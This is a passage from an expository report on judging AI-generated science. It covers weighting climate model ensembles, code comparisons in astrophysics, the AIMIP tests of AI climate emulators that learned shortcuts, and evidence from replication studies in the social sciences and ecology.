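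Many researchers who study the effects of climate change had been using such simple averages. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) urged them to stop treating all models as equally credible. They suggested either leaving out the models that warm implausibly fast or reporting effects at a given level of warming instead of in a given year. The rainfall example takes the second approach, because it concerns a world 3°C warmer, regardless of when that happens. An overly sensitive model reaches 3°C too early, which doesn't matter here, but if its clouds are wrong, its rainfall may be wrong too.

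Adjusting for ancestry addresses a different problem, which is that some families contribute more models than others. When Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to models from large families, the gap in average sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases narrowed. So part of the apparent change in the science came from a change in which families had contributed the most models.

The argument for weighting models equally is that any other choice can introduce new errors. Abramowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which choosing models by past performance alone could give a less accurate average than choosing them at random. This can happen when the best performers are nearly copies of each other. Suppose two good models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their average has an error variance of 0.95. Replacing one of them with a worse model,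 whose error variance is 1.5 but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's, reduces the average's error variance to about 0.63.

The observations researchers use to choose the models also matter. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets* summarises a study of this problem, with Australian rainfall as its example. Selecting models for their performance on one variable made the estimates of other variables worse and the uncertainty ranges too narrow. Selecting separately for several variables and merging the selections gave better results.

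Equal weighting is hard to defend when the archive contains obvious near-copies, or when a model's warming conflicts with the measured record. In other cases, unequal weights need evidence to support them. One test is to treat one model's output as the truth, use its past to choose weights for the others, and see whether those weights improve the forecast of its future. The test is too lenient if the others include a close relative of that model. For the rainfall forecast, an AI scientist could easily report the result with equal weight for each model, with equal weight for each family, and without the models that warm too fast. Readers would need to know if one of these choices changed the 15% decline to 5%.

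### Twelve codes and one galaxy cluster

Astrophysicists made a similar comparison in the 1990s. The Santa Barbara Cluster Comparison Project (Frenk et al., 1999) used twelve codes to simulate the formation of the same galaxy cluster, a huge collection of galaxies, hot gas and dark matter held together by gravity. All the codes started from the same initial conditions and, for simplicity, ignored the heat that the gas would lose by radiation.

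The codes agreed best on the dark matter, which responds only to gravity. They agreed to about 10% on the average gas temperature and on the fraction of the cluster's mass that is gas. They differed most on the total X-ray brightness, and even the codes that resolved the centre of the cluster well agreed only to within a factor of two. X-ray brightness depends on the square of the gas density, so it is very sensitive to the dense centre.

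The differences at the centre depended on the type of code. Some codes used a grid, and others used *smoothed particle hydrodynamics*, which represents the gas as moving particles. In the grid codes, the entropy of the gas (which rises when a shock heats it but not when it is merely compressed) levelled off near the centre, while in the particle codes it kept falling. Agreement among the particle codes was therefore weak evidence about the real centre, and a majority vote among the twelve would have depended on how many groups happened to use each method.

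The comparison could not show which method was right. Tasker, Brunino and colleagues (2008), in *A test suite for quantitative comparison of hydrodynamics codes in astrophysics*, point out that the cluster problem was not defined tightly enough for codes to converge on a single answer. They instead tested two grid codes and two particle codes on four problems with known answers. In a shock tube, all four codes reproduced the main features of the shock, but the particle codes had a large error at the boundary between dense and thin gas, partly because of how the test had to begin. The two types of code gave comparable results when there was about one particle per grid cell in the region of interest.

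Later work traced the difference in the cluster mainly to mixing. Agertz and colleagues (2007) compared codes on simpler flows, including a dense cloud in a fast wind. The cloud broke apart in the grid codes, as theory predicts, but in standard particle codes a false pressure force at the cloud's edge suppressed the ripples that should have broken it up. Mitchell and colleagues (2009) then simulated colliding clusters and found that eddies mixed the gas much more in a grid code than in a particle code. With little mixing, low-entropy gas sinks to the centre and stays there. When developers let neighbouring particles exchange heat, the particle codes also produced level entropy at the centre.

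Grid codes can mix gas too much, so this does not prove that their centres were exactly right. Explaining the disagreement took about a decade and required tests on problems much simpler than a cluster. In the merger example, a second particle code that also gave 0.05 solar masses of ejected gas would add little evidence if the AI scientist's code used particles too. A grid code with the same result would be much better evidence, although both codes might still rely on the same assumptions about how extremely dense matter responds to pressure.

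### Giving several AI scientists the same question

The practical arrangements of AMIP and CMIP would be easy to copy with AI scientists. An organiser could give ten of them the same question, data and answer format, then publish every result. Software could reject reports that lack a required number. The exercise would probably take days, whereas a phase of CMIP takes years.

Independence is much harder to copy. Ten runs of one AI scientist use the same language model, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can have the same blind spots. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models under an AMIP-style protocol, and all eight had likewise learned from the same reanalysis. In the bird example, ten AI scientists might all blame insecticides because each analysed counts from districts where spraying and hedge removal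 occurred together. Their agreement would make a coding error in any one analysis less worrying, but it would not make hedge removal a less likely cause.

An organiser could estimate how much the systems' errors overlap by giving them practice problems with known answers. Suppose each AI scientist is wrong on 20% of the problems. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on 4%. If any two are instead both wrong on 15%, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.69, and the effective number of independent systems among ten is about 1.4. This method could underestimate the overlap on open questions, since practice problems rarely involve a mistake that the whole field is making.

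Disagreement is useful even when the models' errors are strongly correlated. If two AI scientists answer exactly the same question and get clearly different results, at least one of them is wrong, and a checker knows to examine those results. Comparing many runs is therefore an easy way to find unstable results, even though a unanimous answer may deserve little more trust than an answer from a single run.

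To make agreement more informative, the organiser has to vary whatever might be wrong. For the bird decline, one AI scientist could use the volunteers' counts, another could use records of insect numbers, and a third could study districts where farmers removed hedges but sprayed little.

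## The first intercomparison of AI climate models

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) published its first results in May 2026. It tested eight AI climate models with essentially the same experiment that AMIP had used for conventional atmosphere models. By the usual measures, many of the AI models did about as well as a conventional one. Later tests showed that some of them had produced correct trends from the wrong causes.

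### Learning from a reanalysis

All eight models were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that the European weather centre produces by combining observations with a forecast model. The forecast model predicts the next few hours, a statistical procedure adjusts the forecast towards the observations from those hours, and the adjusted state becomes the starting point for the next forecast. Repeating this across decades of observations gives an hourly global record of temperature, wind and humidity.

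Where observations are sparse, the record depends more on the forecast model. Henn and colleagues, who present AIMIP's results, note that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its long-term trends. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write that AI models trained on a reanalysis still rely on physics-based modelling, because worse physics-based models would produce worse training data. An AI model's agreement with a conventional model is therefore not entirely independent evidence.

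### The experiment

Six groups submitted models, which work in quite different ways. ACE2.1-ERA5, from Ai2, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses its own prediction as the next starting point. Google's NeuralGCM solves the standard equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather that fit a given pattern of sea temperatures. The others were NeuralGCM-HRD, a finer-resolution version of NeuralGCM; the related models ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen; DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA; and MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland.

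The rules allowed training only on data from 1979 to 2014. Each group then ran its model five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so that the last ten years served as a test. DLESyM's developers had already trained it on data up to mid-2016, so its training data included the first 18 months of the test period. Most groups also ran their models with the whole ocean surface 2 K and then 4 K warmer (a difference of 1 K equals 1°C).

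The models did not receive the concentration of carbon dioxide, even though it affects the climate. The concentration rises steadily, so a model can use it to identify the year. For example, it averaged about 363 parts per million in 1997 and in no other year in the record. A model could learn to associate that value with the very strong El Niño that began that year, and reproduce the event without learning anything about how the atmosphere works.

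A model that doesn't receive carbon dioxide as an input can wrongly attribute the gas's effects to the oceans, which warmed over the same years. Some models may also fail to reproduce the warming trend. ACE2.1-ERA5 captured much less of the observed warming than a similar earlier version that did receive carbon dioxide, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason.

### Results on five criteria

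Henn and colleagues compared the AI models with ERA5 and with CM4, a conventional model from the American agency NOAA.

| Criterion | AI models | CM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average climate | Usually closer to ERA5 than CM4 was, but most were too cold in the test years | Larger errors |
| Warming trend | NeuralGCM, DLESyM and both ArchesWeather models followed the warmth of 2015–2024 fairly well; ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 fell short | Followed the trend up to 2014, when its data end |
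| Response to El Niño | Errors slightly smaller than CM4's in most models | Slightly larger errors |
| Day-to-day variability | Typically 2–10% too small, although rainfall mostly varied too much | Too large for many variables |
| Oceans 4 K warmer | Anything from strong warming over land to cooling | Land warmed more than the ocean |

The AI models had an advantage on average climate because they were trained on ERA5, while nobody had tuned CM4 to match it directly. The El Niño result is more impressive because models with such different designs all learned most of the pattern.

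The AI models diverged most when the oceans were 4 K warmer. Physical theory and conventional models suggest that land should then warm by more than 4 K. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close. The ArchesWeather models warmed, but no more over land than over ocean. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and MD-1.5 warmed the air over the ocean too little and cooled the land, which is implausible.

DLESyM's result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model needs a sea temperature at every point on its grid, so its developers fill in the land by interpolating between the coasts. In the warmer runs, they added the 4 K to these values as well. The design makes the model less likely to use them but does not prevent it, so some of the warming over land may have come directly from the input.

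### Removing an input

In November 2026, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues examined the models' trends more closely in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K from 1981 to 2014. The middle 90% of runs by physics-based models gave 0.63 to 1.06 K. For the AIMIP models, the range was −0.28 to 1.18 K, more than three times as wide. Without MD-1.5, in which the land cooled slightly, the range was still more than twice as wide.

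A model could produce a trend close to ERA5's for the wrong reason. To look for such cases, Baxter and colleagues used ACE2-ERA5, an earlier model that is related to Ai2's AIMIP entry and takes carbon dioxide as an input. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* that ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the warming at different heights outside the tropics better than physics-based models did.

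Baxter and colleagues ran ACE2-ERA5 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration held constant. Both sets used the observed ocean warming. With constant carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared. In physics-based models, average land warming falls only from 0.90 to 0.60 K when researchers hold carbon dioxide and other outside influences at preindustrial levels, because warmer oceans also heat the land. ACE2-ERA5 had learned to base nearly all of its land warming on the carbon dioxide input.

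Tests on the historical record could not reveal this, because carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together throughout. If people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air while the oceans continued to warm, the model would probably simulate far too little warming over land.

The test also takes little computing time. The 37 runs with constant carbon dioxide cover roughly 1,550 simulated years, and *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model simulates about 1,500 years a day. An AI scientist could run the same test on each input of any emulator it builds, provided it has some idea of how much of the trend should remain when that input is held constant. For one pattern of summer winds over Europe, holding carbon dioxide constant left 31% of the trend in both ACE2-ERA5 and the physics-based models, so ACE2-ERA5 seems to have attributed about the right share of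 that trend to carbon dioxide.

Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above most weather. Most AIMIP models simulated this cooling, although neither cause was among their inputs. They had probably learned to associate warmer oceans with a colder stratosphere. That association may fail as the ozone layer recovers, because one cause of the cooling will weaken while the oceans keep warming.

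### Comparing training years with later years

High above the equator, the wind switches between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. This cycle, the quasi-biennial oscillation, arises within the atmosphere rather than from sea temperatures. Only cBottle reproduced it. Its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5's from 1980 to 2014 in every run, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

cBottle generates each snapshot separately, so it cannot carry a cycle forward from one snapshot to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned which stratospheric winds went with each pattern of sea temperatures in the training years. The organisers had withheld carbon dioxide data, which models could have used to infer the date, but the pattern of sea temperatures could also indicate the date.

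The same model did not memorise everything. With the long-term trend removed, the correlation between its land temperatures and ERA5's rose from 0.78 in the training years to 0.87 in the test years, although the model was 0.85 K too cold on average in the test years. Sea temperatures largely determine land temperatures, so the model had a real relationship to learn. A checker therefore has to compare the training and test years separately for each variable that a claim depends on.

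It also helps to look at the whole series, not just the fitted trend. Global land temperature in the ArchesWeather runs jumped abruptly between 1981 and 1994, in a year that varied between runs. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jump, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

### Checking linked variables together

Physical theory often requires two quantities to change together. The Southern Hemisphere's summer jet stream has moved towards the pole since 1981, and theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the Antarctic, about ten kilometres up. ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen simulated the shift without the growing contrast, a discrepancy that checking the jet stream alone would have missed.

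Such checks can also expose faults in the reference data. In physics-based models, the tropics warm more at high altitude when the air lower down becomes moister, and the AIMIP runs show a somewhat weaker form of the same link. In ERA5, however, the lower air became drier until the 1990s. Other reanalyses differ from ERA5 on this, and the drying may be an artefact of how it incorporated observations. The AI models mostly failed to reproduce the drying, and may have been right in this case.

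In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Zhang (2026) applied a similar check to soil. Rain wets the ground, which then releases water for weeks and cools the air. None of the emulators Zhang tested keeps track of soil moisture. The correlation between evaporation on a summer day and rainfall two to four weeks earlier is weak even in ERA5, at 0.043. The ACE2 emulators kept 17–23% of the correlation in their training data, and NeuralGCM kept 19%. NeuralGCM did retain about 97% of ERA5's persistence in summer land temperature, measured relative to the ocean, so someone who checked only temperature would have concluded that it retains information about the state of the land.

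Zhang also ran the same diagnostics on the emulator and its training data to find which errors came from the data and which the emulator introduced. SHiELD, a physics-based model, has between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold. An emulator trained on SHiELD had the same excess, while one of identical design trained on ERA5 roughly matched ERA5. The excess therefore came from the training data, which would have to be improved to fix it. Neither SHiELD nor ERA5 showed the loss of soil memory, so fixing that error requires a better emulator.

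This matters for the rainfall example, because dry soil in spring can reduce rainfall in summer. An AI scientist could compute the same delayed correlation in the emulator and in the climate simulations it was trained on. If most of the correlation is missing from the emulator, the forecast of 15% less rain may underestimate the drying.

### Separating carbon dioxide from warmer oceans

The historical record contains only one combined history of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, so more careful training on that record may not separate their effects. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, made new training data in which the two were unrelated. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years. The oceans warmed by 1 K a year in every run, and every 30 days the carbon dioxide concentration changed to

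X = 2ⁿ X₀

where X₀ is a central value and n is a random number between −2 and 2. The concentration could therefore jump to anything from a quarter of the central value to four times it.

An earlier emulator of SHiELD, trained only on historical conditions, predicted that land would cool when the oceans were 4 K warmer. The new one, trained on a mixture that included the random runs, reproduced SHiELD's warming pattern with a typical error of 0.22 K. A version trained without the random runs did worse. Passing these tests did not rule out other faults. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the new emulator was stable for five centuries and then warmed by 1.6 K within about eight years. Clark and colleagues do not yet know the cause.

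Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, propose a method that needs no new simulations. Their emulator always receives the same reference value of carbon dioxide, s₀, and a separate term adds the known immediate effect of the actual value, s:

prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Here G is the emulator, x is the current state of the atmosphere, z stands for the other inputs, such as ocean temperature, and Γ is the known effect. They then train G further on the original data. Because carbon dioxide never changes in G's inputs, G cannot use it as a substitute for ocean warming. The method reduced errors by 18–32% in simulated climates where carbon dioxide and ocean temperature were badly mismatched.

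Yao and colleagues also proved that the approach can recover the true response under certain assumptions, and they formalized the core argument in Lean. One assumption is that carbon dioxide acts on the system only through the effect that Γ describes. Lean cannot check whether that holds for the real atmosphere.

### Climates that nobody has observed

Clark and colleagues could report an error of 0.22 K because they could run SHiELD with warmer oceans and compare its output with the emulator's. Beucler and colleagues point out that such a test establishes that an emulator matches its reference model, not that it matches the Earth. They add that nobody can verify the physics-based models for unobserved climates either.

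When Yao and colleagues applied their method to a model trained on ERA5 and held carbon dioxide constant, the model kept more of the warming that the observed oceans imply. This makes the result more plausible, but they could not compute an error because there is no correct reference value for such a model.

Physical reasoning can still eliminate some models, since one that cools the land when the oceans are 4 K warmer is almost certainly wrong. But if one model warms the land by 5 K and another by 6 K, and both pass every consistency check, we can't use observations to tell which is closer, because there are none of a world with oceans 4 K warmer. Agreement with CM4 would show only that a model resembles CM4.

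Past climates can partly test how emulators perform outside their training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests ocean emulators on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently. The emulators reproduced both the average change and the variability of that climate. However, the reference was again a simulation. The researchers also chose this period partly because its average conditions differed only modestly from those in the training data, whereas strong future warming would differ much more.

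### Whether the spread of AI models measures the uncertainty

When researchers cannot measure a forecast's error, they often use the spread of many runs as a guide. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the AIMIP models with five conventional ones. It splits the variation in monthly land temperature into differences between runs of the same model, which reflect chance variations in the weather, and differences between the averages of different models.

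| Variance of monthly land temperature (K²) | AI models | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs of one model | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| Between models | 0.73 | 2.18 |

The AI models also produced milder extremes. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than 1 K lower in the AI models than in the conventional models, mainly because the AI models had a weaker seasonal temperature cycle.

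Landsberg and colleagues checked both groups against ERA5, because a larger spread is not necessarily better. If a group of models has the right spread, each tenth of its simulated values should cover about a tenth of the real ones. Too many real values fell at the extremes of the AI models' range, so that range was too narrow. The conventional models' range was too wide, and by a larger margin. The AI models were therefore better calibrated for monthly weather in the recent past, although they had the advantage of having been trained on ERA5.

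Landsberg and colleagues found small differences between AI models, whereas Baxter and colleagues found that AI models disagreed much more than physics-based ones about warming. The results differ partly because the first study measured monthly temperatures and the second measured a 34-year trend. Monthly temperatures mostly follow the seasons, which every AI model had learned from the same reanalysis. The trend is a small signal, and capturing it barely improves a model's score when it is trained on short forecasts. Landsberg and colleagues also left cBottle and MD-1.5 out of their main comparison.

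With oceans 2 K warmer, the variance between the AI models roughly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.42 K². This increase is a useful warning that the models are outside their training conditions, but it does not measure how wrong they are, because errors they share do not add to the spread. If an AI scientist in the rainfall example trained five emulators on the same climate simulations, the spread between the emulators would mostly reflect differences in training. A better uncertainty estimate would start with the spread of the original simulations and add the emulators' errors on held-out simulations.

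## What the reproducibility crises revealed

Researchers had trouble repeating published findings long before AI scientists began to produce them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looks back on hundreds of attempts to repeat studies in those fields. About half of the well-powered attempts gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. Cancer biologists had similar trouble repeating laboratory experiments. Many scientists call this problem the replication crisis. The projects that followed measured how much each way of repeating a study can detect, and they give a baseline for AI-generated findings.

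### Three ways to repeat a study

*Reproduction* means obtaining the same result from the same data and analysis. *Robustness* means that a result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new data. The new data can come from an archive, as long as the original study did not use them, so replication is possible even in sciences that cannot rerun events.

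In the bird example, suppose the AI scientist reports that each extra spraying per year goes with an 8% larger decline. A checker runs the same script on the same counts and also gets 8%, so the claim is reproducible. Another analyst then adds to the analysis old records of hedge removal that came with the counts. The figure drops to 1%, which could easily be chance, so the claim is not robust.

Now suppose nobody recorded the hedges. Ten analysts try different ways of measuring spraying and filling gaps in the counts, and all of them get between 6% and 9%, so the claim looks robust. Someone then tests it on bird counts from a neighbouring country and finds no link. The original result may have been a fluke, or farmers in the other country may use a less harmful insecticide.

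A claim can also pass all three tests and be wrong, for example if farmers in both countries removed hedges wherever they sprayed.

### What SCORE found

The largest study of all three is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and carried out by 865 researchers. It drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The main results appeared in Nature in April 2026.

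| Test | What SCORE tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 papers | 53.6% reproduced precisely, 73.5% at least approximately |
| Robustness | One claim from each of 100 papers, with at least five new analyses per claim | 74% of the new analyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | 274 claims from 164 papers | 55.1% of claims replicated, or 49.3% when each paper counts equally |

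In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started with a random sample of 600 papers. Only 144 came with data, and the team could rebuild the dataset for another 38. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if its effect was within 15% of the published one and its p-value within 0.05. They confirmed the exact numbers for about 77 of the 600 papers, or 13%, mainly because they had no data for most of the others.

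When the original researchers had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, only 11% reproduced precisely and 38% at least approximately. An AI scientist can save its data and code automatically, so its papers should reproduce much more often than human papers do. A failure to reproduce would still not prove the finding wrong. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the study, lists incomplete documentation, mistakes by the checker and differences between computers as other possible causes.

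The robustness results depend on what counts as the same result. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Only 34% of the new analyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. About a quarter of the new analyses did not reach the original conclusion: 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found the opposite effect.

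Most of the new samples in the replication study were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results to replicate, and these are more likely to come from studies that overestimated the effect by chance. Replications with existing data succeeded about as often as those with newly collected data, which is encouraging for sciences that depend on archives.

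Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from asking whether the original estimate lay inside the replication's confidence interval. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which is lenient because the original data already supported the claim. Anyone who asks an AI scientist to replicate a result should choose the definition of success before seeing the outcome.

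SCORE's percentages probably do not carry over to astronomy or climate science. A planet's orbital period, for example, is easier to measure again than an advertisement's effect on shoppers. A more general lesson is that the results of the programme's three tests were only weakly related. An organisation that can reproduce every AI-generated finding but replicate only a few cannot assume that the reproducible ones will replicate.

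### Predicting which claims will hold

If someone could predict with little effort which claims would fail, checkers could start with those. SCORE tested predictions by both people and machines. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of collecting human forecasts. Forecasts based on prices in a market where participants traded were right for 73% of claims, while those from small groups that discussed each claim before giving estimates were right for 68%. Only 37 replications were available to score the forecasts, so either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

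Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues built three AI systems that did worse, and none could tell the claims that replicated from those that did not (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026).

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, in three rounds, to predict whether claims would replicate. Teams were scored by the average squared gap between their forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50% scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, and all fifteen did in the second. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that eight of fifteen did in the third. Of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth.

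That gap is large enough to help decide what to check first, but the forecasts can't replace checking, since about four in ten of the most trusted claims failed. The third round had only 41 claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a real solution. All of these forecasts were about studies of people, and a model that has learned the warning signs in psychology papers may miss those in an AI-written analysis of star brightness.

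### Same birds, different answers

Ecologists have tested robustness on their own data. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 170 teams and gave each team one of two unpublished datasets. One came from an experiment in an English wood, where researchers had moved blue tit chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. Teams had to work out how far competition with siblings affects a chick's growth. The other dataset recorded grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings on 351 plots in Australia, and teams had to work out how grass affects the number of seedlings.

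On average, the blue tit analyses showed clearly that chicks with more siblings grew less. But individual results ranged from a strong negative effect to almost none, and a few teams found a significant effect in the opposite direction. For the eucalyptus, the average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant, some showing that grass reduces the number of seedlings and others that it increases it. A reader who saw only one of those significant results could have concluded either.

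The teams differed in which variables they included and how much of the data they used. About half of the blue tit models left out at least 29% of the chicks. The broad wording of the questions probably also caused some of the spread, since "growth" could mean weight or leg length. Other ecologists rated each analysis from its description, without regard to the result, and poorly rated analyses were no further from the average answer than well-rated ones. Expert review of the methods would therefore not have picked out the unusual results.

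An AI scientist could make this kind of test routine. In the bird example, four ways to measure spraying, three ways to handle missing counts, five sets of other variables to adjust for, and two statistical models might give 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 analyses, which a laptop could run in an afternoon. Reporting all 120 results would show whether the claim depends on one lucky choice. Gould and colleagues caution that someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and that adding implausible ones can make the results less informative.

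### Small studies and missing results

Many ecological studies are also too small to reliably detect the effects they look for. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues estimated it for ecology and evolutionary biology in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (2023), using 87 meta-analyses that combine the results of 4,250 studies. After they corrected for unpublished results, the average power was 15%, well below the 80% that researchers usually aim for.

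Low power makes published effects too large as well as too rare. Suppose insecticides really reduce a bird population by 10%, and a study estimates this with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The result is significant only if the estimated reduction is at least 1.96 × 11, or about 22%. The study has a 15% chance of producing an estimate that large, which would be more than twice the true effect. Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues estimate that published studies across ecology and evolutionary biology exaggerate effects about fourfold on average.

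Combining studies can still give a misleading result if those with unimpressive findings are never published. Of 50 meta-analyses with a significant average effect, 33 lost their significance after a correction for selective publication. The correction is uncertain because it treats differences between small and large studies as signs of selective publication, and those differences can have other causes.

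*Decoupling both local and global abundance from global range size* describes a possible example. Ecologists had long accepted that bird species with more individuals in a given place also occupy larger ranges, and an earlier meta-analysis had found a strong correlation of 0.74. According to that analysis, more than half a million unpublished null results would be needed to cancel the pattern. A later team calculated more than half a million such results from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' sightings, and found no relationship. The team suspects that selective publication produced much of the original correlation but has no direct evidence, and eBird has its own biases.

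Nobody has yet run a replication project across the whole of ecology. *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies* (Yang, van Zwet and colleagues, 2024) instead used 88,218 published effects to estimate how often exact repeats would succeed. The estimate was 38% to 56% for results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and 75% for a p-value of 0.001. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that researchers published everything and that conditions never change. An AI scientist that takes its starting assumptions from this literature will inherit the exaggerated effects.

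### How many positive findings are true

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, that the reliability of a field's findings depends on what share of the hypotheses it tests are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. With a power of 0.8, they detect 40 of the 50 real effects. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, they also get a positive result for 5% of the 950 false hypotheses, which is 47.5. Only 40 of the 87.5 positive findings, or 46%, are true.

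In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the threshold,

share of positive findings that are true = π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × α]

| True hypotheses among 1,000 | Power | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 14% |

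Ecology's typical power of 15% does as much damage here as a fivefold drop in the share of true hypotheses.

Flexible analysis further lowers the share of positive findings that are true. Suppose researchers try other analyses whenever a test comes out negative, and turn a fifth of the negatives into positives this way. With 50 true hypotheses and a power of 0.8, they report 42 true positives and 228 false ones, so only 16% of their positive findings are true.

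One objection is that effects in nature are rarely exactly zero, so hypotheses do not divide neatly into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* simulates fields in which effects vary continuously and counts an effect as true if it is large enough to matter. In these simulations too, exaggerated estimates were more common when such effects were rare, power was low or bias was high. The main argument therefore holds without a strict division into true and false, although the exact percentages depend on it.

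Cheaper tests could move a field down the table. An ecologist who has to spend two summers collecting data to test an idea will choose one that seems likely to be right. If an agent can test an idea on archived data for a few cents, it makes sense to try unlikely ideas too, and the share of true hypotheses might fall from 5% to 1%. The number of tests also grows. With 100,000 hypotheses, 1% of them true, the agent would find 800 real effects and 4,950 false ones. If it then reports only the positive results, readers cannot see the 94,250 negative ones that would have made them doubt the positive ones.

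Nobody has measured whether this is happening, and AI might instead improve the odds that a tested hypothesis is true. A system that has read the whole literature on farmland birds could propose better hypotheses than a typical ecologist. If 20% of those hypotheses were true, 80% of the positive findings would be true. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at choosing hypotheses faster than the cost of testing falls.

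AI scientists can also use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 for 1,000 hypotheses. This eliminates almost all false positives but also misses most real effects. A study with a power of 0.8 at the old threshold has a power of only about 0.1 at the new one, so the agent would find one of ten real effects. Restoring the power to 0.8 would take roughly three times as much data, which an archive of past observations may not contain. A threshold of 0.001 is a compromise that would yield about three real effects and one false positive.

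Such corrections work only if the agent counts every test, including the ones it abandoned. They also account only for chance, so they cannot help separate the effect of insecticides from that of hedge removal.

### How well the remedies work

Sharing data has the most direct support, because nobody can reproduce a result without the data. It is less clear how much sharing makes results more accurate. Papers with shared data and code reproduced much more often in SCORE, but that may be because careful researchers are more willing to share. Even so, the proportion of journals in the SCORE sample that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

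*Preregistration* means publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data. This should make it harder to try many analyses and present the best one as the original plan. Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials publicly, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, such as the quality of the standard treatments that new drugs were compared with, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

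In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, which removes the incentive to hide negative findings. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the difference, and a lower rate of positive results does not prove that the positive ones are true.

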